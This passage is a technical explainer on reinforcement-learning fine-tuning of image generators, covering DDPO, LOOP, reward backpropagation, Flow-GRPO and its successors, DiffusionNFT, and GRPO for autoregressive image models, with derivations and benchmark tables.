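Training at this scale required two changes to DDPO. Zhang and colleagues mixed in ordinary denoising training on captioned images to preserve image quality. They also subtracted the average reward of the whole batch from each reward, because DDPO's running average for each prompt is impractical when most prompts come up only once. But a batch mixes easy and hard prompts, so a fairly good picture for a hard prompt can score below the batch average, and the update then makes that picture less likely.

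### Several pictures for each prompt

Drawing several pictures for the same prompt avoids that problem, because each picture then competes only with others that had the same task. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, call their version LOOP, for leave-one-out PPO. It draws $K$ pictures per prompt and compares the reward $r_i$ of each with the average of the others:

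$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

If four pictures receive rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, the best one has an advantage of $1 - 0.67 = 0.33$, the worst has −0.33, and the two in the middle have 0. LOOP otherwise works like DDPO, with the same probability ratio and clipping.

The purpose is to reduce the noise in each update. Gupta and colleagues state that the variance falls by a factor of $K^2$, but averaging $K$ independent estimates only divides it by $K$. Leaving a picture out of its own average keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

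The group trained Stable Diffusion 2 on five kinds of requirement from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts about composition, using the benchmark's automatic scores as rewards. The table gives average scores on held-out prompts. GORS is a supervised finetuning method released with the benchmark.

| Requirement | Base model | GORS | DDPO | LOOP, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
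| Shape | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Texture | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Spatial relations | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Number | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Both reinforcement-learning methods improved every score, some much more than others. LOOP added between 0.25 and 0.28 points on colour, shape and texture, but only 0.08 on spatial relations and on number. This comparison is rough because the scales differ between categories. Still, a spatial score of 0.21 leaves most of the problem unsolved, even when training targets it directly.

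It is unclear how much of LOOP's lead over DDPO comes from the better comparison. Both methods were given the same number of prompts, so LOOP with $K = 4$ learned from about four times as many pictures and took longer to train. With two pictures per prompt, LOOP scored 0.68 on colour and 0.18 on spatial relations, no better than DDPO. However, in a small side experiment with an aesthetic reward, the leave-one-out average did better than DDPO's running average.

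The benefit of DDPO's own refinements is clearer. DDPO scored 0.68 on colour and 0.69 on texture, while the basic policy gradient, which lacks the probability ratio, the clipping and the subtracted average, scored 0.64 on both.

### Learning from scored or ranked pictures

Reward-weighted finetuning needs no policy gradient at all. The model generates pictures, a program scores them, and ordinary denoising training continues on those pictures, with more weight on the good ones. The loss for one picture is the usual denoising error multiplied by a weight $w$,

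$$w\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2, \qquad w \propto e^{\beta r(x_0, c)},$$

where $\beta$ controls how much the reward matters. With $\beta = 2$, a picture with a reward of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with a reward of 0.5. A cruder version discards every picture below a threshold and treats the rest equally.

This method is easy to add to existing training code, but it did worse than reinforcement learning in all three early comparisons. DDPO reached higher rewards from the same number of scored pictures. Black and colleagues attribute this to the denoising loss, which is only loosely related to a picture's probability, so weighting it only approximately optimizes the average reward. DDPO also trained on fresher pictures, because it drew 256 per round while the weighted method drew 10,000. The weighted method improved when the group drew new pictures more often,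 but it never caught up. Fan's group found that the weighted method often produced oversaturated pictures. In the Pinterest study, the method raised the detection score for familiar objects to 0.152, about half the gain from reinforcement learning.

In *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, a survey of the field, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that reward weighting has trouble finding solutions far from its data, and that selecting good pictures works only if the base model draws them often enough. Policy gradients also have a similar limit, because they learn only from pictures that the model draws, as the dolphin on its bike illustrates. But unlike a single round of weighting, they keep drawing from the improved model, so an occasional success can become frequent enough to build on. Repeated rounds of weighting share this advantage.

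Preference-pair training uses two pictures for the same prompt, of which one is better. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from language models that skips the separate reward model. Ma and colleagues give the loss for a better picture $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ as

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(y^+ \mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(y^- \mid c)}\right]\right),$$

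where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Before training, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the better picture gains probability relative to the worse one, measured against the base model in each case. Since nobody can compute the probability of a whole picture, the version for image generators, Diffusion-DPO, also treats denoising as a sequence of decisions.

The pairs of pictures need not come from human choices. A detector could rank a picture with four giraffes above one with three when the prompt specifies four. But researchers usually collect the pairs once, before training. Gupta and colleagues note that this limits the method to what the collection covers, whereas LOOP scores new pictures as the model changes. They did not test the two methods against each other. The model would learn little from a ready-made collection about a constraint that people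 rarely checked when choosing between pictures.

### Passing gradients through the reward

A policy gradient treats the reward as a single number, although many rewards come from neural networks that could provide much more. If the score changes smoothly with the pixels, a computer can calculate how each pixel should change to raise it. It can then trace that information back through the sampler to the weights:

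$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0} \cdot \frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}.$$

ReFL and DRaFT, both from 2023, are early examples of reward backpropagation. The method needs no random steps, and each image shows how to adjust millions of weights instead of providing only a single overall score.

When the reward is a count from a detector, its derivative with respect to the pixels is not useful for training. Suppose a picture has three clear giraffes and a vague shape that the detector identifies as a giraffe with confidence 0.85, and the program counts only detections above 0.9. A small change to the pixels might raise the confidence to 0.86, but the count and the reward would stay the same. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it does not exist at the threshold, where the count jumps from 3 to 4. The number of misspelled letters on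 a sign has the same problem. A developer could instead use the detector's confidence as the reward, because it varies smoothly, but the model would then learn to make giraffes more recognizable, not necessarily to draw four of them. A policy gradient avoids the problem because it does not require the reward's derivative.

Even with a smooth reward, the second factor causes two problems, which Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*. The computer must store the network's internal values for every step, which takes too much memory with large models. The gradient is also multiplied again at each step on its way back. If each of 25 steps enlarged it by 20%, it would grow to about 95 times its original size.

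Earlier methods therefore follow the gradient through only part of the process. ReFL picks one late step, estimates the finished picture from it and ignores the other steps. DRaFT-LV, a variant of DRaFT, uses only the final step and averages over several draws of noise. DRTune includes several steps but cuts the links between them. LeapAlign replaces the whole path with two long jumps, which can be inaccurate.

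In June 2026, Wang's group published FlowBP, a common framework that generates the picture normally, saves every intermediate image, and then recomputes only a few steps with gradients switched on. One version, FlowBP-Lagrange, makes LeapAlign's jumps more accurate by combining the network's predictions at several points along each jump. The group trained FLUX.1-dev with each method, using the preference score HPSv2.1 as the reward, and then tested the resulting models on GenEval.

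| GenEval category | Base model | ReFL | DRaFT-LV | DRTune | LeapAlign | FlowBP-Lagrange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Counting | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Position | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Attribute binding | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

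FlowBP-Lagrange has the highest overall score, mostly because of attribute binding. Its gain in counting is five more correct pictures out of 320, and the much simpler DRaFT-LV did better at counting. No version of FlowBP scored above 0.27 on position.

The choice of reward probably explains much of this pattern. People who compare two pictures are likely to notice a cup in the wrong colour, but less likely to check which side of the umbrella it is on. HPS, which was trained on such comparisons, did no better than guessing when Tang's group tested it on layouts. Flow-GRPO instead used a GenEval-style detector check as its reward and raised the position score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from under 0.25 to over 0.95. The base models differ, so these results don't compare the algorithms directly, but even an efficient algorithm trained on a preference score gains little reward for putting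 the cup on the correct side.

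## How does Flow-GRPO train a flow-matching model?

In May 2025, Liu and colleagues published Flow-GRPO, which applies policy-gradient training to flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5. It treats denoising as a sequence of decisions, as DDPO does, and takes its update rule from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 to train language models on mathematics. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the reward, then compares each output's reward with that prediction. GRPO instead compares the rewards of several outputs for the same prompt, which saves the memory a second network would use.

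### A sampler without chance

DDPO relies on the fresh noise in each denoising step, which a flow model's usual sampler leaves out. That sampler solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which specifies how fast the image changes at each moment:

$$dx_t = v_\theta(x_t, t)\,dt.$$

The lack of fresh noise is a problem for GRPO, which has to compare the probability of each step under the current network with its probability under the network that generated the image. A deterministic step gives no useful ratio between the two. A probability density can be calculated by tracking how the flow stretches and squeezes the space around an image, but this takes a lot of computation. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes much of the research on training flow models online as a search for ways around this difficulty.

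The other problem is exploration. Reinforcement learning improves a model by trying different actions and keeping those that work, but with a deterministic sampler, all the variety comes from the starting noise, which the network does not control.

### Adding noise without changing the distribution

Flow-GRPO adds noise at every step, which turns the sampling process into a stochastic differential equation (SDE). The noise alone would leave the images too noisy, so Flow-GRPO also adds a correction that cancels its effect on the overall distribution. Individual images take different paths, but their distribution at each noise level $t$ stays the same as before.

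We can explain the correction by considering a large set of half-finished images with density $p_t(x)$ at the point $x$. Generation runs from $t = 1$ (pure noise) to $t = 0$ (a picture), so $s = 1 - t$ measures progress.

1. With the deterministic sampler, every image moves with velocity $-v$, and the density changes at the rate $\partial p/\partial s = \nabla\cdot(p\,v)$. This only expresses that images move around and none appear or vanish.
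2. Fresh noise of strength $\sigma_t$ makes the cloud spread out like ink in water. This adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\nabla^2 p$ to the rate.
3. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the added term equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\cdot(p\,\nabla\log p)$.
4. An extra push $u$ on every image adds $-\nabla\cdot(p\,u)$. The choice $u = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log p$ cancels the spreading exactly.

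The push points towards regions where images are denser. Its direction, $\nabla\log p_t$, is called the score, and a flow model never learns it directly. However, the score follows from the velocity. Since $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ and $v = x_1 - x_0$ in flow matching, simple algebra gives $x_t + (1-t)v = x_1$, so the network's velocity also provides an estimate of the noise in the image. For Gaussian noise, the score is this estimate divided by $-t$:

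$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)}{t}.$$

Putting everything together gives the rule for a step of length $h$, from $t$ to $t-h$:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\right] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $a$ sets the overall noise level, which is 0.7 in Flow-GRPO. Liu and colleagues reach the same formula through a longer derivation, in which they first construct a random process that runs from picture to noise and then reverse it.

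In effect, each step replaces some of the old noise with new noise. Halfway through generation, at $t = 0.5$, the old noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. With $h = 0.1$, the correction subtracts 0.049 times the estimated noise, which lowers that standard deviation to 0.451, and the last term adds new noise with a standard deviation of 0.22. The total variance is then $0.451^2 + 0.22^2 \approx 0.25$, the same as $0.5^2$. The ordinary movement along $v_\theta$ then makes the image cleaner.

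The correction is needed to preserve the distribution, though summaries sometimes leave it out. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), for example, gives an equation with only the velocity and the noise. With the full rule and 40 steps, Liu's group could not see any difference between pictures from the random and deterministic samplers.

### The KL penalty

Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian distribution. Its mean $\mu_\theta$ is everything in the rule except the last term, and its variance is $\sigma_t^2 h$. The program can therefore calculate the probability of a step just as DDPO does. As in DPOK, the KL penalty is a squared distance between the means that the trained network and the base model predict, and here it reduces to a distance between their velocities:

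$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{base}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2 h} = \frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t} + \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\right)^2\|v_\theta - v_{\text{base}}\|^2.$$

The factor in front of the velocities depends on $t$, and for $a = 0.7$ it is about $1.6\,h\,(1-t)/t$. With steps of equal length, a given change in velocity adds 81 times as much to the penalty at $t = 0.1$, when the network is generating the fine details, as at $t = 0.9$, when it is forming the layout. This should suit counting and position, which depend on the layout, because the network can rearrange the giraffes with little penalty but is penalized much more for changing details such as their fur.

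### One update, step by step

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of four giraffes" and the model draws a group of four pictures, with 4, 3, 5 and 2 giraffes. The counting formula gives rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.177, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The three-giraffe and five-giraffe pictures have an advantage of 0, so they affect training only through the KL penalty. Every step of the four-giraffe picture gets +1.41, and every step of the two-giraffe picture gets −1.41.

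A picture's advantage depends on the rest of its group, so a wrong picture can have a high advantage. If three pictures show two giraffes and the fourth shows three, the fourth has an advantage of +1.73 although its count is wrong. This helps early in training, when correct pictures are rare. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare failures large negative advantages. If 23 of 24 pictures are right and the other shows three giraffes, the failure has an advantage of −4.8 and each success has +0.2.

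The program then goes through the stored steps of each picture and computes the same probability ratio as DDPO,

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{p_\theta(x^i_{t-h}\mid x^i_t, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x^i_{t-h}\mid x^i_t, c)},$$

where $c$ is the prompt. Training adjusts the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big].$$

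$G$ is the number of pictures in the group, $T$ is the number of steps, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $\delta$ is a small number that limits the size of the update. The clip function keeps its first argument between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$.

At the start of an update, both networks are identical and every ratio is 1. As the steps of the four-giraffe picture become more probable, the network itself learns to produce some of the movement that the fresh noise happened to supply. Clipping works as in DDPO. A step of the four-giraffe picture stops contributing once its ratio rises above $1+\delta$, and a step of the two-giraffe picture stops once its ratio falls below $1-\delta$. If a ratio has moved the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the update can still correct it. After training, the developer goes back to the deterministic sampler and runs it with the improved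 velocity.

### The training recipe

Liu et al. generated a group of 24 images for each prompt, at 512 by 512 pixels. Each training round used 48 groups, or 1,152 images. They set the weight of the KL penalty to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering, and to 0.01 for PickScore.

The base model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only small add-ons called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), each of which adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large weight matrix. Liu's group used add-ons of rank 32. At that rank, the add-on for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has 64,000 adjustable numbers, compared with a million in the full matrix.

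For the GenEval task, the group generated training prompts from the benchmark's own templates. They removed prompts that appear in the test set, including those that only swap the order of two objects. They also used more prompts of the types that the base model found hard:

| Type of prompt | Base model's score | Share of training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.24 | 41% |
| Counting | 0.50 | 29% |
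| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 18% |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 6% |
| Colours | 0.81 | 6% |
| Single object | 0.98 | 0% |

For text, GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, all asking for a sign with particular words on it.

The sampler took only 10 steps per picture during training, compared with 40 in normal use. Ten-step pictures from the random sampler have visible flaws, such as shifted colours and blurred details. These flaws matter little to GRPO because it only compares pictures within a group, which all have the same disadvantage, and a detector can usually still count blurry objects. In tests without the KL penalty, reducing the steps from 40 to 10 made training more than four times as fast on all three tasks (GenEval, text and PickScore), with the same final reward. Using five steps brought no consistent further gain and sometimes slowed training.

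A moderate noise level works best. In Liu's tests on text, $a = 0.1$ gave too little variety and the reward rose slowly. Training sped up as $a$ increased to 0.7, did not improve further at 1.0, and failed at higher levels, where the pictures were so poor that every reward was zero. Tong, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with their own variant of the method in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) and found 1.0 clearly worse than 0.7. So 0.7 looks like a sensible default, but the upper limit probably depends on the task and the method.

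Liu and colleagues also kept the groups of pictures and replaced only the update rule. They tried finetuning on the best picture in each group, weighting all pictures by reward, and training on preference pairs of the best and worst pictures. Flow-GRPO outperformed all three on both GenEval and PickScore. Preference-pair training came second, in a version that updated the picture-generating network every 40 training steps. Reward weighting did not improve over time.

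### DanceGRPO

*DanceGRPO* (2025), published by a separate team in the same month, also turns the sampler into a random process and applies GRPO to its steps. Both teams described their work as the first of its kind. DanceGRPO covers older diffusion models as well as flow models, and video as well as images. Most of its rewards measure preference or overall similarity to the prompt, whereas Flow-GRPO's best-known results come from training with a detector-based reward.

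DanceGRPO differs from Flow-GRPO in some details. It starts all the pictures in a group from the same noise, so that differences in reward come only from the noise added during generation. It can also update the network on a random subset of the steps to save time.

By 2026, Liu, He and Li had counted more than 200 papers that build on this approach. Many address one of three weaknesses: every step gets the same credit, generating images takes most of the training time, and the method needs a random sampler to compute its probabilities.

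### Which step deserves the credit?

*TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the effect on the reward differs between steps. The researchers added noise at only one step, kept the others deterministic, and recorded how much the PickScore reward varied across 24 pictures for each of 200 prompts. The variation was greatest when they added noise at one of the first three steps, and close to zero when they added it near the end.

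TempFlow-GRPO uses the same procedure, called trajectory branching, for training. The sampler runs without noise up to step $k$, splits into several branches by adding different noise to each, and finishes every branch without noise. Since the branches differ only in the noise at step $k$, any difference in reward must come from that step. Suppose six branches end with 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 and 2 giraffes. The noise that led to four has an advantage of +1.73, the noise that led to two has −1.73, and the update applies only to step $k$. Training repeats this for every step.

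He and colleagues use four starting noises with six branches each, which keeps the total at 24. They compare each branch only with others from the same starting noise. Otherwise, a branch could seem better just because its starting noise favoured four giraffes.

He and colleagues also change how much each step counts. In Flow-GRPO's gradient, a step's influence is proportional to $\sqrt{h(1-t)/t}$. With steps of equal length, a late step at $t = 0.1$ has nine times the influence of an early one at $t = 0.9$, although the late step barely affects the picture. They multiply each step's term by its noise level, $\sigma_t\sqrt{h}$. The factors that depend on $t$ then cancel, so steps of equal length have the same influence.

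On GenEval, TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.95 after about 2,000 training steps, compared with about 5,600 for Flow-GRPO. Most of the gain seems to come from the new weighting, the simplest change, which alone raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92 after 1,200 steps. Branching added about five points and grouping by starting noise about two. Comparing by training steps favours branching because it ignores the extra computation needed to finish and score a new set of pictures for every step at which the program branches. With PickScore as the reward, however, TempFlow-GRPO was also ahead in computing time.

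Branching is older than image generators. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) relates it to "vine" sampling in TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, and notes that another method, BranchGRPO, lets the branches split again.

DenseGRPO, from Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), gets credit for individual steps out of an ordinary noisy path. At each point on the path, it finishes the picture without noise and scores it. The credit for a step is the change in this score:

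$$\Delta R_t = R_{t-1} - R_t.$$

Suppose the picture would have shown three giraffes, but the noise in step 4 changes that to four and the noise in step 7 changes it back to three. Flow-GRPO gives both steps the same advantage. DenseGRPO gives step 4 a credit of +0.25 and step 7 a credit of −0.25. Deng's group plotted these credits and found that nearly all late steps had negative ones, which suggests that the usual noise level is too high near the end. DenseGRPO therefore sets a separate noise level for each step.

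Tong's group uses the same differences in TP-GRPO (TurningPoint-GRPO) but argues that they miss delayed effects. An early step may change the reward only slightly and still lead to a better finished picture. The method looks for turning points, which are steps where the reward stops moving against the path's overall trend and starts moving with it. It credits each of these steps with the whole change in reward from that point to the finished picture.

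Tong and colleagues then trained several methods on the same hardware and settings. On GenEval, Flow-GRPO ended at 0.967, TempFlow-GRPO with only its branching at 0.970, and the two versions of TP-GRPO at 0.971 and 0.973. These differences are too small to matter much. TP-GRPO had a larger advantage with PickScore, where it needed about 700 training steps to match what Flow-GRPO reached after 2,300, and it stayed ahead when both had the same computing time. This is probably partly because a preference score changes a little with almost every step, while the number of giraffes usually stays the same, which leaves most steps with zero credit. Better credit seems to speed up training more than it raises the final score on GenEval, where Flow-GRPO already comes close to the maximum.

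### Making the pictures cheaper

For each update, Flow-GRPO draws many pictures and then runs the network again on their steps to compute the ratios. MixGRPO, from Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), reduces this work by adding noise only within a short window of consecutive steps. For example, if the sampler takes 25 steps and the window covers steps 1 to 4, it adds fresh noise in those four steps and follows the deterministic rule for the other 21. Only the noisy steps have probabilities, so only they enter the objective, and the program computes four ratios per picture instead of 25. The advantages still come from the finished pictures.

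After a set number of training rounds, the window moves towards the later steps, so the network first learns the layout, where noise has the largest effect, and then the details. Li's group found that this order worked better than choosing the steps at random. A window that stayed on the early steps also did fairly well.

The program still has to finish each picture before scoring it. A faster version, MixGRPO-Flash, takes fewer deterministic steps after the window by using a more accurate equation solver. This does not work before the window, because the noise that follows amplifies the solver's errors and spoils the pictures. Compared with DanceGRPO on FLUX, MixGRPO cut training time by almost half and MixGRPO-Flash by 71%, and both ended with better preference scores. Those experiments used preference rewards, so they do not establish that the savings carry over to counting.

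How far the window can shrink is also unclear. When Tong's group limited the noise in TP-GRPO to eight steps, the results improved slightly, but with four steps they dropped sharply. The group thinks the four-step window missed turning points in later steps. Li's moving window eventually reaches those steps, unlike the stationary one.

Flow-GRPO is also wasteful because it discards every picture after one round, even a rare success on a hard prompt. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the best picture for a prompt together with all its intermediate images. When the prompt comes up again, the model generates 23 new pictures, and the stored one completes the group of 24.

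The stored picture comes from an older network, which biases the update unless the program corrects for it. Putting the older network's probabilities into the ratio $\rho$ would make clipping limit the distance from that older network instead of the size of the current update. In a test of this approach, clipping affected over 40% of the stored pictures. OP-GRPO instead multiplies the whole objective by the ratio of the entire path's probability under the recent network to its probability under the older one, which reduced the clipped share to 11.8%. In the last few steps, the noise is so small that tiny changes in the network produce enormous probability ratios, so OP-GRPO keeps only the earlier part of a stored path and has the current network redraw the rest.

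On average over its tasks, OP-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final results in 34.2% of the training steps. That figure depends on how well the researchers ran Flow-GRPO. In the OP-GRPO experiments, Flow-GRPO scored 0.68 on GenEval after 1,020 steps, while in He's experiments it had reached 0.82 after 1,200. The two groups also report very different step counts for reaching 0.95, so speed-ups from different papers are hard to compare.

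### Learning without step probabilities

DiffusionNFT, by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), avoids the random sampler. NFT stands for negative-aware finetuning. The method returns to the ordinary flow-matching objective, in which the network predicts the velocity of a picture mixed with noise, but modifies it so that the network can also learn from bad pictures.

The model first draws a group of pictures with any sampler, and a program scores them. Each raw reward $R$ becomes a number $r$ between 0 and 1:

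$$r = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{Z},\ -1,\ 1\right),$$

where $Z$ sets the scale. With $Z = 0.25$, the pictures with 4, 3, 5 and 2 giraffes get 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

The program then mixes fresh noise $\epsilon$ into each finished picture $x_0$, as in the original training, and computes the true velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$. In its simplest setting, the loss is

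$$r\,\|v_\theta - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|(2v_{\text{old}} - v_\theta) - v\|^2.$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the network that generated the images. The expression $2v_{\text{old}} - v_\theta$ is as far from $v_{\text{old}}$ as the new prediction $v_\theta$ is, but in the opposite direction.

For simplicity, suppose the velocity is a single number, the old prediction is 3, and the true velocity for some picture is 5.

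- If the picture is good ($r = 1$), only the first term counts, and the new prediction moves towards 5.
- If it is bad ($r = 0$), only the second term counts. The mirror image moves towards 5, so the new prediction moves towards 1, away from the bad picture.
- If it is average ($r = 0.5$), the two terms balance and the prediction stays at 3.

Training therefore moves the network towards the velocities that lead to four giraffes and away from those that lead to two, without using step probabilities. Another setting controls how far it moves. A separate network generates the pictures, and its weights are a running average of the trained network's. When Zheng's group copied the new weights over immediately instead, training was fast at first but then became unstable. Updating the average too slowly made learning slow. They settled on updating it quickly early in training and more slowly later.

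The term for bad pictures is essential. Without it, the method resembles the reward-weighted finetuning that did poorly in earlier comparisons, and the rewards collapsed almost immediately in Zheng's experiments.

DiffusionNFT needs only finished pictures and their scores, so it does not have to store the intermediate images and can use the deterministic sampler or a more accurate solver. The choice of sampler or solver affects the result because DiffusionNFT uses the pictures as training examples as well as comparing them. It did better with the deterministic sampler than with the random one, whereas Flow-GRPO learned well from visibly flawed pictures.

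Zheng and colleagues also object to Flow-GRPO on theoretical grounds. The formula that converts velocity into a score holds for a network that has learned to reverse a particular noising process. Flow-GRPO adjusts the individual denoising steps, and nothing guarantees that the adjusted network still matches any such process. DiffusionNFT preserves the match because it always trains on images with added noise. The objection is sound in principle, but Flow-GRPO achieves its high scores with the ordinary deterministic sampler, so any mismatch has not prevented it from learning the task.

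Dropping classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the network both with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, also reduces computation. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.24 on GenEval without guidance and 0.63 with it. DiffusionNFT started from the model without guidance and reached 0.98 in about 1,000 training rounds, while Flow-GRPO used guidance and took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Zheng's group measured speed-ups of 3 to 25 times in running time across four tasks. The two methods differ in their loss, sampler and use of guidance, so the comparison does not show how much of the speed-up comes from doing without step probabilities.

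## How are token-by-token generators trained, and does planning in words help?

Autoregressive generators draw each image token at random from probabilities that the network outputs. Training can use these probabilities directly, whereas Flow-GRPO has to add noise to a deterministic sampler before it can compute the probability of a step. Some autoregressive generators can also write text, so researchers have trained them to describe a picture in words before drawing it.

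### A probability for every token

The probability of a whole image $x$ for a prompt $c$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_\theta(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. Janus-Pro-7B builds a picture of 384 by 384 pixels from 576 tokens. Once the picture is finished, one pass through the network gives all 576 probabilities.

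GRPO works for token-by-token generators as it does in Flow-GRPO, with tokens in place of denoising steps. For example, if training raises the probability of a token in a good picture from 0.020 to 0.023, the token's probability ratio is 1.15.

Training can also change how varied the network's choices are. The usual measure of this is entropy,

$$H_t = -\sum_{x} p_\theta(x \mid x_{<t}, c)\,\log p_\theta(x \mid x_{<t}, c),$$

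where the sum runs over the vocabulary (16,384 tokens in LlamaGen). If two tokens have a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06.

Flow-GRPO fixes its noise level in advance, and training changes only the mean to which the noise is added. No single step becomes less random, though the finished pictures can still become more alike. But an autoregressive network can learn to put nearly all its probability on one token at each position. The pictures in a group then look almost the same and earn similar rewards, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. Entropy can also rise during training until the pictures turn into noise.

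### Picking good pictures or learning from them

Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought (CoT). *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether related methods help image generators. The main model was Show-o, which fills in several image tokens at a time over 18 steps instead of producing them strictly in order. It scored 0.53 on GenEval.

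The group first used best-of-20 without training Show-o. A vision-language model checked whether each of the 20 pictures matched the prompt, and the group kept the one with the highest probability of "yes". This raised the score to 0.61, or 0.63 after the group finetuned the vision-language model on 288,000 labelled examples.

Checking the picture at every step worked much worse. When Show-o continued only from the unfinished picture the picker rated best, the score stayed at 0.53, and finetuning the picker raised it only to 0.55. Early pictures were too blurry to judge, and late ones were too similar to tell apart. The researchers then built PARM (Potential Assessment Reward Model), which starts rating a picture only once it is clear enough, usually between steps 8 and 12. It drops pictures that seem unlikely to match the prompt when finished and picks the best of the rest. Show-o scored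 0.67 with PARM.

Guo and colleagues also trained Show-o with direct preference optimization on 10,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect picture, which raised the score to 0.62. A second round with pairs from the improved model raised it to 0.65. Picking and training helped with different requirements:

| Show-o on GenEval | Counting | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
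| Best-of-20, finetuned picker | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Two rounds of preference training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Training and best-of-20, both with PARM | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The combined method needs up to 20 pictures per prompt, and without the picking, the same trained model scores 0.69. On the stronger Janus-Pro, picking helped much more than training. Training on preference pairs raised the score from 0.80 to 0.83, while picking the best of 20 pictures with PARM raised it to 0.91. The group made all its training prompts from GenEval's templates, leaving out those in the test set, so the finetuned pickers were trained on the same kind of prompt they were tested on.

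A further version, PARM++, explains in words why the chosen picture fails to match the prompt, if it does fail, and Show-o then redraws it, up to three times. These corrections raised the score from 0.61 to 0.70. Show-o first had to be trained to follow such criticism, which lowered its score without a picker from 0.53 to 0.51.

### Training the image tokens alone

In *AR-GRPO*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to LlamaGen without written reasoning. Their reward added up CLIP and HPSv2 scores for how well the image matched the prompt, a score for image quality, and a vision-language model's rating of realism. The GenEval scores of the largest LlamaGen model they trained changed as follows.

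| GenEval category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.750 | 0.791 |
| Two objects | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Counting | 0.197 | 0.228 |
| Colours | 0.550 | 0.593 |
| Position | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Attribute binding | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Overall | 0.306 | 0.324 |

The model got better at drawing recognizable objects in the right colour, but no better at arranging two objects or matching each to its colour. The reward is the most likely reason, since HPS had also failed to identify correct layouts in Tang's test. When Yuan and colleagues left out any one of the three kinds of reward, the overall score fell to between 0.225 and 0.260, below the untrained model's.

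Entropy fell throughout training. In a separate experiment, LlamaGen generated images from category names instead of prompts. Its score for how much of the variety in real photographs it covers fell from 0.46 to 0.40 with the KL penalty and to 0.32 without it.

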